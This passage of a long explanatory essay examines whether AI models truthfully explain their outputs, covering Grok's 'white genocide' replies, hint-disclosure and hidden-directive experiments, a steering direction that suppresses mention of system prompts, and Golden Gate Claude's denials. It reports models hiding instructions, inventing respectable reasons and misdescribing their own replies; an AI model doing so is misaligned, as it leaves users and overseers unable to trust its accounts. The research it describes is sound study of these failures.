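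The afternoon denial shows how Grok's explanations and the news coverage of them can become circular. One of its two sources, NDTV, had quoted Grok as saying that its creators *had* instructed it. NDTV also reported that the fault seemed to be fixed within hours and that a 2025 court ruling had called the genocide "imagined", and both details appear in the denial. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Sparks Uproar After Bizarre 'White Genocide' Rants* (2025) reports that Grok had told the other source, Business Insider, about a bug from "incorrectly weighted" training data. If the denial drew on that Business Insider article, Grok was citing its own earlier answer as news. IBTimes UK then attributed the "temporary misalignment" explanation to xAI, whose statement doesn't mention training data.

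Grok's "rogue employee" account is the clearest case of Grok repeating xAI's statement. Apart from the word "rogue" and the jokes, nearly all of it is in xAI's post: the date, the lack of permission, the political response, the breach of company values and the round-the-clock team. The accounts agree because xAI had just published these details, so their agreement is no evidence that Grok had any access to the cause.

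Grok also used this explanation for a 15 May answer in which it questioned whether six million Jews died in the Holocaust. When a user asked why, it blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). Futurism (2025) quotes one reply that repeats this explanation and another that defends the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

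The unauthorised change may have caused Grok's Holocaust answer. The instruction that Grok recited to Tufekci told it to distrust mainstream accounts, and The Decoder suggests that this distrust may have spread to the Holocaust. But Grok gave that answer the day after the South Africa replies stopped. The prompt that xAI published that Thursday, which Newsday quotes, also contained the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media," so an approved instruction could have produced the same answer. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the answer and the change were connected, while *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that xAI attributed the answer to the change.

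Reading and retrieval don't explain the version that Mediaite received. No known post or article contained the story about embeddings, and a chatbot's context would not ordinarily show how engineers had repaired it. The passage refers to Grok in the third person and moves from cause to repair to "restoring normal function", like a software company's incident report. A model trained on many such reports can write another without any information about the incident. If xAI's statement is true, this is fairly pure confabulation. The answers about "incorrectly weighted" data may have begun in the same way and then spread through retrieval.

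A single reply can also mix these sources. In the reply NDTV quotes, Grok could have read the instruction in its context, taken the suspicion about Musk from X, and used general knowledge of how xAI advertises it to say that the instruction conflicted with its truthful design. The wording does not show which part came from which source.

Settling the matter would require knowing what was in Grok's context each time somebody asked. xAI gave the minute the change began but not when it ended, so nobody outside the company can tell which questions reached Grok while the instruction was present. Outsiders also can't see which posts and articles Grok had retrieved. xAI's statement concerns the bot that replies to posts on X, but the afternoon denial links to a conversation in the separate Grok chat window. If the chat window ran on a different prompt, the Grok that denied the instruction may never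 have received it. xAI could clear up most of this by releasing its logs. Researchers who write the instruction themselves don't have this problem, because they know when it is present.

### Whether the recited instruction is genuine

Tufekci warned that Grok might have hallucinated the text it gave her. Fraser did not think the exact wording was real either, but he thought Grok had used the available evidence to piece together a scenario that described what "basically happened". Platformer advised against trusting any chatbot on such a point, "Grok in particular", and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* calls Grok "not a reliable reporter".

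Grok told Tufekci that the text had entered its system on Wednesday. A prompt does not normally record when it was last edited, so Grok probably guessed at least this detail or took it from somewhere else, most likely from posts about its behaviour. This does not discredit the rest of its account, but it means Grok was adding inferences to whatever it could read.

The best evidence for the text is its overlap with the reply about Kennedy. Both contain the order to accept white genocide as real, and both pair it with the claim that "Kill the Boer" is racially motivated. Because Grok made the Kennedy remark during an intrusion and without a question to prompt it, that part of the instruction is probably close to something Grok actually received. (The remark was public, so Grok could also have copied it into the recital. Even then the content would go back to a moment when the cause was active.)

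The recital includes the words "even if the query is unrelated", which are missing from the Kennedy remark. They would explain why the subject turned up in answers about HBO and baseball, and that makes the recital persuasive. But someone inventing an instruction to explain off-topic replies would write much the same words. By Wednesday afternoon it was widely known on X that the replies were off-topic, and Grok could read X. The words' close fit with the behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, and the part of the text about accepting the narrative deserves more trust than the part about relevance. xAI's summary, "a specific response on a political topic", is compatible with the text with or without those words.

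Grok had recited an instruction correctly before. In February 2025, a user asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to share its instructions. Grok called Musk "a notable contender", but its answer also included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation (Euronews, 2025). Several X users pointed out the same instruction. Babuschkin then confirmed it in a post on X, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. He denied that Musk was involved and wrote that he was "glad we're keeping the prompts open".

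The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates both the users' reports and Babuschkin's confirmation to 23 February. It also notes that the supposedly open prompt contained an order never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep Grok from accidentally including the prompt in answers. Euronews' fact-checkers supported his claim that the instruction about Musk was gone, and found that Grok now named Musk without qualification.

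So Grok can report a hidden instruction accurately, and its recital of one should not be dismissed as invention merely because a chatbot produced it. But February was an easier case because the line was short, it was still in the prompt when people asked, and several of them found it before xAI removed it. One confirmed recital also doesn't show how often Grok invents instructions, since xAI could not confirm an invented one. In February Babuschkin acknowledged the line that users had quoted. The May text is much longer, and xAI has released only its one-clause description of the change, which is too general to verify any sentence that Grok recited.

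## Experiments on whether models disclose the instructions and hints that shaped an answer

Unlike the people who questioned Grok, researchers can choose the text that a model reads. They put a hint or an instruction into the context, confirm that it changes the answer, and see whether the model mentions it.

### How the hint test works

These experiments usually use multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one option. The cued option is usually wrong, so a model that chooses it probably did so because of the cue. Researchers keep only the cases where the answer switches to the cued option, and count how often the model mentions the cue in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer.

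Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each with four options. Researchers then repeat the questions, adding to each that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option. The model keeps its answer on 120 questions, switches to the professor's option on 60, and switches to some other option on 20. If the chain of thought mentions the professor on 24 of the 60 questions where the model switched to the professor's option, the disclosure rate is 40%. The other 140 questions don't count, even if the model discusses the professor's advice and rejects it.

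The 20 stray switches, however, show that the model sometimes changes its answer for no obvious reason. They are spread over two options per question, about ten each, so perhaps ten of the 60 switches to the professor's option would have happened without the professor. If the model did not mention the professor in any of those ten, it mentioned the professor in 24 of the 50 answers that the cue changed, or 48%.

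In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether models disclose what shaped their answers. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they gave models biased worked examples, such as ones with a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The bias shifted the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in its prompt in 25% of the relevant cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

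### What more recent tests found

Young gave the same six types of cue to 12 open-weight models. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied little with model size but a lot with the type of cue. Models acknowledged the cue 79.4% of the time when it was an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

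Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young used more explicit cues and a broader criterion for acknowledgement, and the provider may also have updated the model, so the difference doesn't show that models have become much more open since 2025.

The criterion for acknowledgement can change the result substantially. For the professor cue, Young's first classifier, which began with a keyword search, found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases. A second classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and found acknowledgement in only 53.9%. The models therefore mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often not as a reason for their answer. For example, a model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to B has mentioned the cue but not acknowledged that it influenced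 the answer.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models graduate-level science questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option. Gemma-3 4B chose that option 63% of the time, and its reasoning left out the cue in 39% of those cases. The corresponding figures were 71% and 48% for Gemma-3 12B, and 41% and 46% for Qwen-3.5 9B.

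These figures include answers the models might have given anyway, because Nguyen and colleagues did not require the cue to have changed the answer. Without a cue, Gemma-3 12B got about two thirds of the questions wrong. If it spread those errors evenly over three wrong options, it would have picked the cued one about 22% of the time without the cue. That is well below 71%, so most of the cued answers probably came from the cue, but some of the apparent concealment may not be real.

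Users often see only the final answer, which discloses much less than the reasoning. Young's keyword search found a mention of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rates were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer may omit the cue without any intent to hide it. Still, someone who cannot read the reasoning will miss most of these disclosures.

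### Asking the model directly

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) added a follow-up question to the hint test and ran it on 11 models, including Grok 4. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. This rate isn't comparable with Young's because it includes trials where the hint had no effect. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, they confirmed noticing one 99.4% of the time. For Grok 4, the two rates were 21.4% and 98.6%.

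Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it, whether or not it had used the hint before. The follow-up was also a leading question. When Mehta told models in advance to look for hints and report them, they always did so, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. That figure may be too high, since Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also occur in denials. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious when a chatbot says "yes" to a question about whether it has hidden instructions.

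Models can more easily invent an explanation when asked why they gave an answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which normally include Albert Einstein. They then prefilled the model's reasoning with a sentence saying that the model hated humans and so must leave Einstein out. The models usually left him out. When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, Qwen3-8B disclosed the planted reason 1.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-235B 17.9%. With a milder planted reason, that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, the rates rose to 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%.

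The models often gave respectable reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields, instead of the planted one. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the planted motive in its reasoning and then decided that it "can't reveal that irrational bias", so it evidently still had access to that motive when it invented another. However, the system prompt in that transcript had told the model that its reasoning was private and that users could not see it without permission, which comes close to inviting concealment.

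Hao and colleagues also tested the same instruction in the user's message and in the system prompt. It told DeepSeek-R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list of the five most important American presidents, again giving hatred for humans as the reason. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model explained that the user had asked for the omission. When it was in the system prompt, the model mentioned it in its reasoning but told the user that the list favoured presidents who had reshaped the nation's borders or government. This rationalisation arose in a situation much like Grok's on 14 May, when users asked about an operator's instruction that was probably still in force. But the case study covered one model and used a deliberately hateful instruction, so it doesn't show how often models rationalise in this way. Grok itself often named an instruction when users asked.

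### Hidden directives that models were told not to mention

Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, studied system prompts that contained a directive and a ban on talking about it. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts, each with the same user question but two different system prompts, one containing a harmless directive and the other a harmful one. Harmless directives included using metric units or formal British English. Harmful ones included promoting a fictional investment product or putting a security flaw into code.

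Each prompt gave the model an expert persona and presented the directive as part of that expert's knowledge. It also banned phrases such as "based on my instructions" and "system prompt", and included an example of reasoning that reached the desired conclusion without them. In one pair, a user asks for three long-term investment strategies. The harmless prompt makes the model a retirement planner who favours diversified index funds, and the harmful one a strategist who steers clients towards holding only three to five stocks.

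Eight models answered the questions four times under each prompt, although the results for MiniMax-M2.5 cover only 60 of the pairs. A keyword detector searched the reasoning for references to instructions or to the ban. The table gives the share of reasoning texts in which it found such a reference.

| Model | Harmless directive | Harmful directive |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 80.5% |
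| Qwen3-32B | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 40.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.1% | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 7.5% |

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mentioned their instructions most of the time whatever the directive, and GLM-5.1 seldom did. Shi and colleagues classify the other five models as selective, meaning they disclose harmful directives more often than harmless ones, but after a correction for testing eight models, the difference is statistically significant only for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Most of the disclosures from these two models revealed that there were instructions but not what they were. They were remarks about the ban, such as a reminder to avoid the "forbidden phrases".

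The difference may arise because harmful directives tend to clash with the persona, rather than because they are harmful. A competent financial adviser, for example, would not recommend a dubious coin. To separate the two factors, Shi and colleagues wrote harmful directives that suited the persona and harmless ones that clashed with it. When they analysed both factors together, the clash predicted exposure and harm did not. But the harmful directives that suited the persona were fairly mild, so this was a weak test of harm. The result would fit Grok's unprompted mention of an instruction that contradicted its answers from the day before.

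Reasoning that avoided the banned words still often revealed the directive. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the reasoning without the system prompt and asked it to guess the directive. In the harmful cases where the keyword detector had found nothing, Gemini identified the specific directive 82.1% of the time. When there was no directive, its guesses matched the one for that task only 11.7% of the time. On a matched set of cases, it succeeded 80.6% of the time from the reasoning and 58.2% from the final answer alone.

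### A direction for not mentioning the system prompt

Shi and colleagues also looked for concealment in the models' activations. They ran MiniMax-M2.5 on pairs of prompts, one with a goal and instructions to hide it and the other with the goal alone, and averaged the differences in activations separately for harmless and harmful goals. The two resulting directions were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.804, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The tokens most closely associated with both directions concerned the system prompt and strict obedience to instructions. They therefore interpret the combined direction as "do not reference the system prompt", which is broader than hiding one particular goal.

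Steering the model along this direction supported their interpretation. Adding it reduced the share of reasoning texts with a keyword mention from 37.5% to 21.9%, and subtracting it raised the share to 43.8%. In one example, the system prompt told the model to recommend a fictional cryptocurrency, StableLedger Coin. Without steering, the model noted this instruction in its reasoning. With steering, it still followed the directive but gave its profession as the reason, writing, "Since I'm a financial advisor, I should recommend StableLedger Coin".

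The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-14B, where adding the direction lowered the rate only from 7.5% to 6.5%. In MiniMax-M2.5, steering also coincided with a drop in obedience to harmful directives. That drop was not statistically significant, but steering may have affected more than what the model mentioned. Shi and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and did not ask them to explain their answers, so the study does not show what the models would have told a user who asked.

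### Why a model may not mention text it can read

The most obvious reason for a model not to disclose its instructions is an order to keep them confidential, like the one in Grok's prompt in February 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lets a model withhold confidential instructions but forbids it to deny having them, even if the operator asks it to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also allows Claude to decline to share a system prompt but tells it basically never to lie. Both documents would allow a model to say "I can't discuss my instructions", but not to invent a reason, as DeepSeek-R1 did for omitting Lincoln. However, a model may not behave as these documents prescribe.

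Training can also discourage disclosure without any such order. Developers want answers that address the user's question, and an answer that began by discussing the operator's prompt would usually seem worse. Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no incentive to explain how it got there. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used such training to make models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training may also influence which hints a model mentions. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

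A hint may influence an answer without appearing in the model's written reasoning. It could make option B more likely from the start, so that the model writes an argument for B and then follows it. The argument would be part of how the model reached B, even though the hint had determined which argument it wrote. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer, in which case the mention doesn't show that the hint influenced the answer.

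An explanation the model gives later is even less directly connected to the cause of the answer, because the model computes it afresh. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that if the explanation leaves out a known cause, the model may have ignored that cause while writing the explanation, or used it without naming it. The text looks the same either way, so researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which happened.

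### Asking why after the instruction is gone

When researchers asked models about their answers in these experiments, the hint or instruction was still in the model's context. In contrast, xAI had probably removed Grok's instruction by the time many people asked Grok about its answers on 15 May. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they plant an instruction, remove it after the model answers, and then ask the model why it gave that answer.

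The closest work is an argument by Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He imagines asking a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model says 7, which doesn't show that it had chosen 7 earlier. A researcher could repeat the game at temperature zero, so that the model is in the same state each time before the final answer, and raise the temperature for that answer alone. The answers can then differ, so the model cannot have settled on a different number in each game beforehand. Shkolnikov argues that a model may likewise produce its reasons only once someone asks for them.

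Grok's case differs because an earlier instruction probably did cause its answers. Researchers could delete a hidden instruction and ask the model again to see whether it still attributes its odd answers to one. As a control, they could insert the same answers into conversations that never contained the instruction and ask the same question. The model would see identical text in both cases, so it should attribute the answers to a hidden instruction equally often, but it would be right only where the instruction had been deleted.

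## Golden Gate Claude: how steering made a bridge intrude, and what the model said about it

Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by altering Claude 3 Sonnet's activations while the model ran, using a method that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had published the same week in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The alteration added no text to the context, whereas in the experiments with hints and hidden directives the model could read the text that changed its answer. Because the paper describes the alteration step by step, anyone can compare the model's explanations of its behaviour with a known cause.

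### How Anthropic found the bridge inside the model

Claude 3 Sonnet processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Templeton and colleagues recorded this list halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The individual numbers have no clear meaning. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic explains that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

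A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break such a list into recognisable parts. Its encoder turns the list into a much longer list of feature values, none of them negative. Its decoder assigns each feature a direction, multiplies the direction by the feature's value, and adds up the results to rebuild the original numbers as closely as it can:

activations ≈ constant + (value 1 × direction 1) + (value 2 × direction 2) + …

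Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the numbers inaccurately and for using large feature values. The second penalty pushes most values to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features had a value above zero. These accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features leave out a good deal of what the model computes. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features stayed at zero throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

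The autoencoder learns features without being told which concepts to look for, so researchers work out what a feature represents afterwards, by looking at the text where its value is high. For one feature in the largest autoencoder, the highest values occurred almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while lower values also occurred on similar bridges and other monuments. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, used a four-point scale to rate how well roughly 1,000 examples matched this description, and it rated those with the highest values as close matches.

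The feature responded to the bridge in other languages as well as English. When the researchers gave Claude the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, this feature had a higher average value than any other feature every time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

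All this shows that the feature detects the bridge, but not that it affects what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond reliably to something and have no further function. They tested whether this feature affects the output by setting its value themselves.

### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues call their method clamping. When the model's computation reaches the middle layer, the autoencoder works out the feature values. The researchers replace the bridge feature's value with a fixed number and leave the other values alone. They also keep the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the only change is along the bridge direction. If x stands for the original activations, f for the feature's natural value, c for the value the researchers set, and d for the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations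 are:

x′ = x + (c − f) × d

The remaining layers then run on x′ as usual. The researchers make this change at every token, including those in the user's question.

Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (3, −1, 2), the bridge direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training data was 2. Clamping the feature to ten times that maximum means c = 20. On a word in a pretzel recipe, the feature's natural value is 0, so the researchers add 20 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (12, 16, 0), which changes the activations to (15, 15, 2).

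In a sentence about San Francisco, the feature's natural value on the word "bridge" might already be 1.5. The researchers would then add only 18.5 times the direction, again bringing the feature to 20. After clamping, the feature has the same value on the pretzel recipe as on a sentence about the bridge, ten times the highest value ordinary text would produce.

The paper reports clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. At that strength, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped, according to Anthropic, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and added that its physical form was the bridge itself.

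Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get interesting results. They suspect they had to because a concept normally activates several related features at once, and they were changing only one. They mostly set the feature to between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times, the model usually broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely.

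### The 24-hour demonstration

Anthropic opened the altered model to the public on 23 May 2024. Visitors to claude.ai could select it by clicking a bridge logo. According to Anthropic, the model would recommend paying the bridge toll when users asked how to spend $10, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

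Willison, the software developer who later examined xAI's published prompts, asked Golden Gate Claude to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination", which would stay open to pedestrians.

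These intrusions look different from the separate paragraphs about South Africa that Grok often added to a normal answer. In the pretzel recipe, the bridge replaces the pretzels, and the rest of the step still reads like a recipe. The different causes could explain this. A model instructed to include a subject can finish its answer before adding it, but steering affects each word as the model chooses it. The published examples are too few and too carefully selected to show that this difference holds in general.

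Anthropic did not say how strongly it had clamped the feature in the public version. In a conversation that a user published the next day, the model introduced itself as Claude and said it had no physical form. The clamp may have been set lower than in the paper, but the wording of the question or random sampling could also explain that reply.

### Why the bridge appeared whatever the question

The layers after the middle one receive activations that would normally mean the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. They respond much as they would to such text, by making words about the bridge more likely. Clamping leaves the other activations in place, so a question about pretzels still affects the answer, and the model writes something that fits both pretzels and the bridge.

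Even a small effect on each token can make an intrusion almost certain over a long answer. Suppose steering gives each token a 2% chance of starting a reference to the bridge. A 100-token answer then has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing no such reference, and a 200-token answer has less than a 2% chance. In practice, the chance varies from token to token, and a first mention makes another more likely because the bridge is then in the context as well as in the altered activations.

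The instruction Grok recited had to state that it applied "even if the query is unrelated". Clamping needs no such wording because it changes the activations at every token, whether or not the query is relevant. Anthropic could limit clamping by changing one feature only when another is active. Its October 2024 follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering*, lists this conditional method among those the company had not yet tried.

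When users asked about the bridge, the model therefore had no instruction to quote. It also couldn't have learned about the demonstration in training, because Anthropic had already released Claude 3 Sonnet in March. To answer accurately, it would have had to detect something unusual in its activations, or notice how often the bridge appeared in its replies and guess that somebody had interfered.

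### How strength changes the result

Anthropic's October evaluation measured what steering does to the rest of a model's behaviour. The researchers tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge changed little. Outside that range it fell sharply, and the limits were about the same for all 29 features. Anthropic refers readers to the original paper for details of the method, so the two probably measure strength in the same units. If so, the setting that made Claude claim to be a bridge was well outside the range of −5 to 5.

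In one example from the evaluation, a topic intruded more as the steering strength increased. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". They then steered a feature for awareness of gender bias. At strength 5, the model completed the sentence, then explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At strength 12, it ignored the sentence, greeted the user and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

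Steering also affected subjects that the feature's label did not suggest. Steering the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and for age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's choices on immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. Anthropic had labelled the features by the text that activates them, which is evidently an imperfect guide to the effects of steering them.

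Prompts have side effects too. Durmus and colleagues gave the model system-prompt-style descriptions of its views on abortion and then asked about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the description generally supported abortion rights and 51.45% of the time when it generally opposed abortion. They did not find that steering was clearly more or less precise than prompting.

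Soon after the demonstration, UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) raised the worry that someone could steer a model to favour a particular politician. These results bear on that worry, because steering the anti-abortion feature within the range that left accuracy mostly intact raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. A model steered this way would not bring up abortion in unrelated answers, such as a pretzel recipe, so users would have much less reason for suspicion than they had with the bridge.

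Researchers later tried to reproduce the demonstration in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. They found a feature for the tower in layer 15 of 32, with a highest recorded value of 4.77. At first they added a fixed amount of the feature's direction to the activations. Unlike clamping, this adds the same amount even where the feature is already active.

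The best steering strength depended on the question. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. The best overall strength was about twice the feature's highest recorded value, or roughly half the typical size of the layer's activations. At five to ten times the highest value, the model almost always wrote gibberish.

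It is unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet could tolerate ten times the maximum. It may be more robust because it is larger, but the two autoencoders also differ. A feature's maximum depends on the autoencoder and the text it has processed, so steering at ten times the maximum may not be equally strong in both models.

Even at the strength that worked best, steering did worse than a plain instruction. The researchers compared the steered model with an unsteered one whose system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. Another language model rated the answers to 400 requests on a scale from 0 to 2. The steered model scored 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the request and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model did better on all three, scoring 1.55 for fluency.

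Clamping made the steered model mention the tower more often without making it less fluent, possibly because it prevents other features from reducing the added concept's value. However, steering eight tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one. The researchers also noticed that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower as if only to meet a requirement, which resembles how Grok added mentions of South Africa to its answers.

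### What the model said about the bridge

On 24 May, Issa Rice posted a long conversation with Golden Gate Claude on GitHub under the title *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024). It opens with the model welcoming Rice to the bridge and describing the views on a beautiful spring day. When Rice asked who it was, the model said it was Claude, an AI living "in the cloud as computer code", and was "particularly fascinated" by the bridge.

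Rice then asked the model why it was obsessed with the bridge. It denied having "any particular obsession or fixation" and said that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks. It had no such role, so this was a rationalisation that made its behaviour sound like part of a job. The word "obsessed" may have partly prompted the denial, since the model began by saying that it was an artificial intelligence, as chatbots often do when users attribute feelings to them.

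Rice asked more neutrally why the model kept mentioning the bridge. "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge," it replied, although Rice had said the opposite and all three of its earlier replies had named the bridge. It contradicted itself by claiming that its greeting had not mentioned the bridge at all and had "only described views of the iconic bridge".

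The model then wrote that when Rice had asked who it was, it had "decided to be whimsical" and pretend to be in San Francisco. Its reply to Rice contains no such pretence, so the explanation is wrong even about what the model had said. A reader can see this without knowing anything about steering.

It also offered to stop mentioning the bridge, so Rice proposed a game in which it could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model accepted and promised not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". During the game, it managed only one reply without naming either. Rice had asked how it was, and it wrote about low fog and the winds that blow through the bay area. In the next reply it named San Francisco and said it would try not to mention "the massive bridge". When Rice declared the game lost, it admitted that it "couldn't resist".

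The second round ended sooner. When asked where it was, the model mentioned a bright orange colour and churning fog, and said these were hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When Rice asked why it had mentioned San Francisco, it claimed it had not done so in that round. Rice pointed out that it had lost again, and it agreed. On the third attempt, it described the bridge rising "majestically into the air". In its last reply, it said it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge, a sight that "demands attention", and might as well embrace it.

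The table sorts these accounts by whether the model admitted raising the subject, what cause it gave, and what intention it claimed.

| What Rice did | Did the model admit raising it? | Cause it gave | Intention it claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked why it was obsessed | No | Its role of informing people about landmarks | To be helpful |
| Asked why it kept mentioning the bridge | No | The bridge was its first image of San Francisco | To be whimsical |
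| Said it had lost the first round | Yes | It had not heeded the rules carefully enough | None; it could not resist |
| Asked why it mentioned San Francisco | No | Rice's question about its location | To imply that it was somewhere else |
| Said it had lost the second round | Yes | Avoiding the bridge was harder than expected | None; it was trying to avoid it |
| Said it had named the bridge again | Yes | The bridge demanded attention | None; it could not resist |

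The model was wrong about whether it had raised the subject all three times Rice asked why, and right all three times Rice said it had broken the rules. The admissions may show only that the model tended to agree when a user told it plainly what it had done. Six replies are too few to be sure, but Rice's wording predicts the model's answers better than anything in its earlier replies does.

Rice asked the model for an explanation three times, and it never suggested that anybody had altered it. Its stated cause changed from a job to an image of San Francisco to the beauty of the bridge, although the steering was presumably the same throughout, since Anthropic describes a fixed setting. If these explanations had depended on the real cause, they should have been more consistent.

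It is harder to judge whether the intrusions were intentional. Anthropic meant the bridge to intrude, but none of the model's replies mentions that possibility. Steering made words about the bridge more likely before the model wrote them, so it would have been wrong to call them accidents. But there is no sign that the model decided to be whimsical. "Cannot resist" is the best description it gave, because during the game it had been told to avoid the bridge while the clamped feature pushed it towards mentioning it.

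This final admission could still have come entirely from the conversation. By then the context contained two lost rounds, a third failure and Rice's comments on each, from which any reader could have concluded that the model could not avoid the subject. The admission therefore does not meet Lindsey's internality criterion, which excludes knowledge that a model gets by reading its own output. The reason the model gave, the bridge's beauty, was also false, since it had nothing to do with the clamped feature.

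Anthropic thought that repeatedly mentioning the bridge eventually made the model aware of its obsession, but repetition was not always enough. The model denied mentioning the bridge even after three replies that named it. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, the Golden Gate experiment partly inspired Lindsey's study of introspection in newer models.

The clamping may have contributed to the denials. It gave the bridge feature the same value at every token, whether or not the text mentioned the bridge, so later layers could no longer use this feature to tell which sentences were about the bridge. They still had other information about the words. The model could therefore have found the mentions in another way, and it did acknowledge them when Rice insisted. Nobody can confirm this explanation from the conversation alone, because the conversation does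 not include the model's activations.

### What Rice's conversation leaves open

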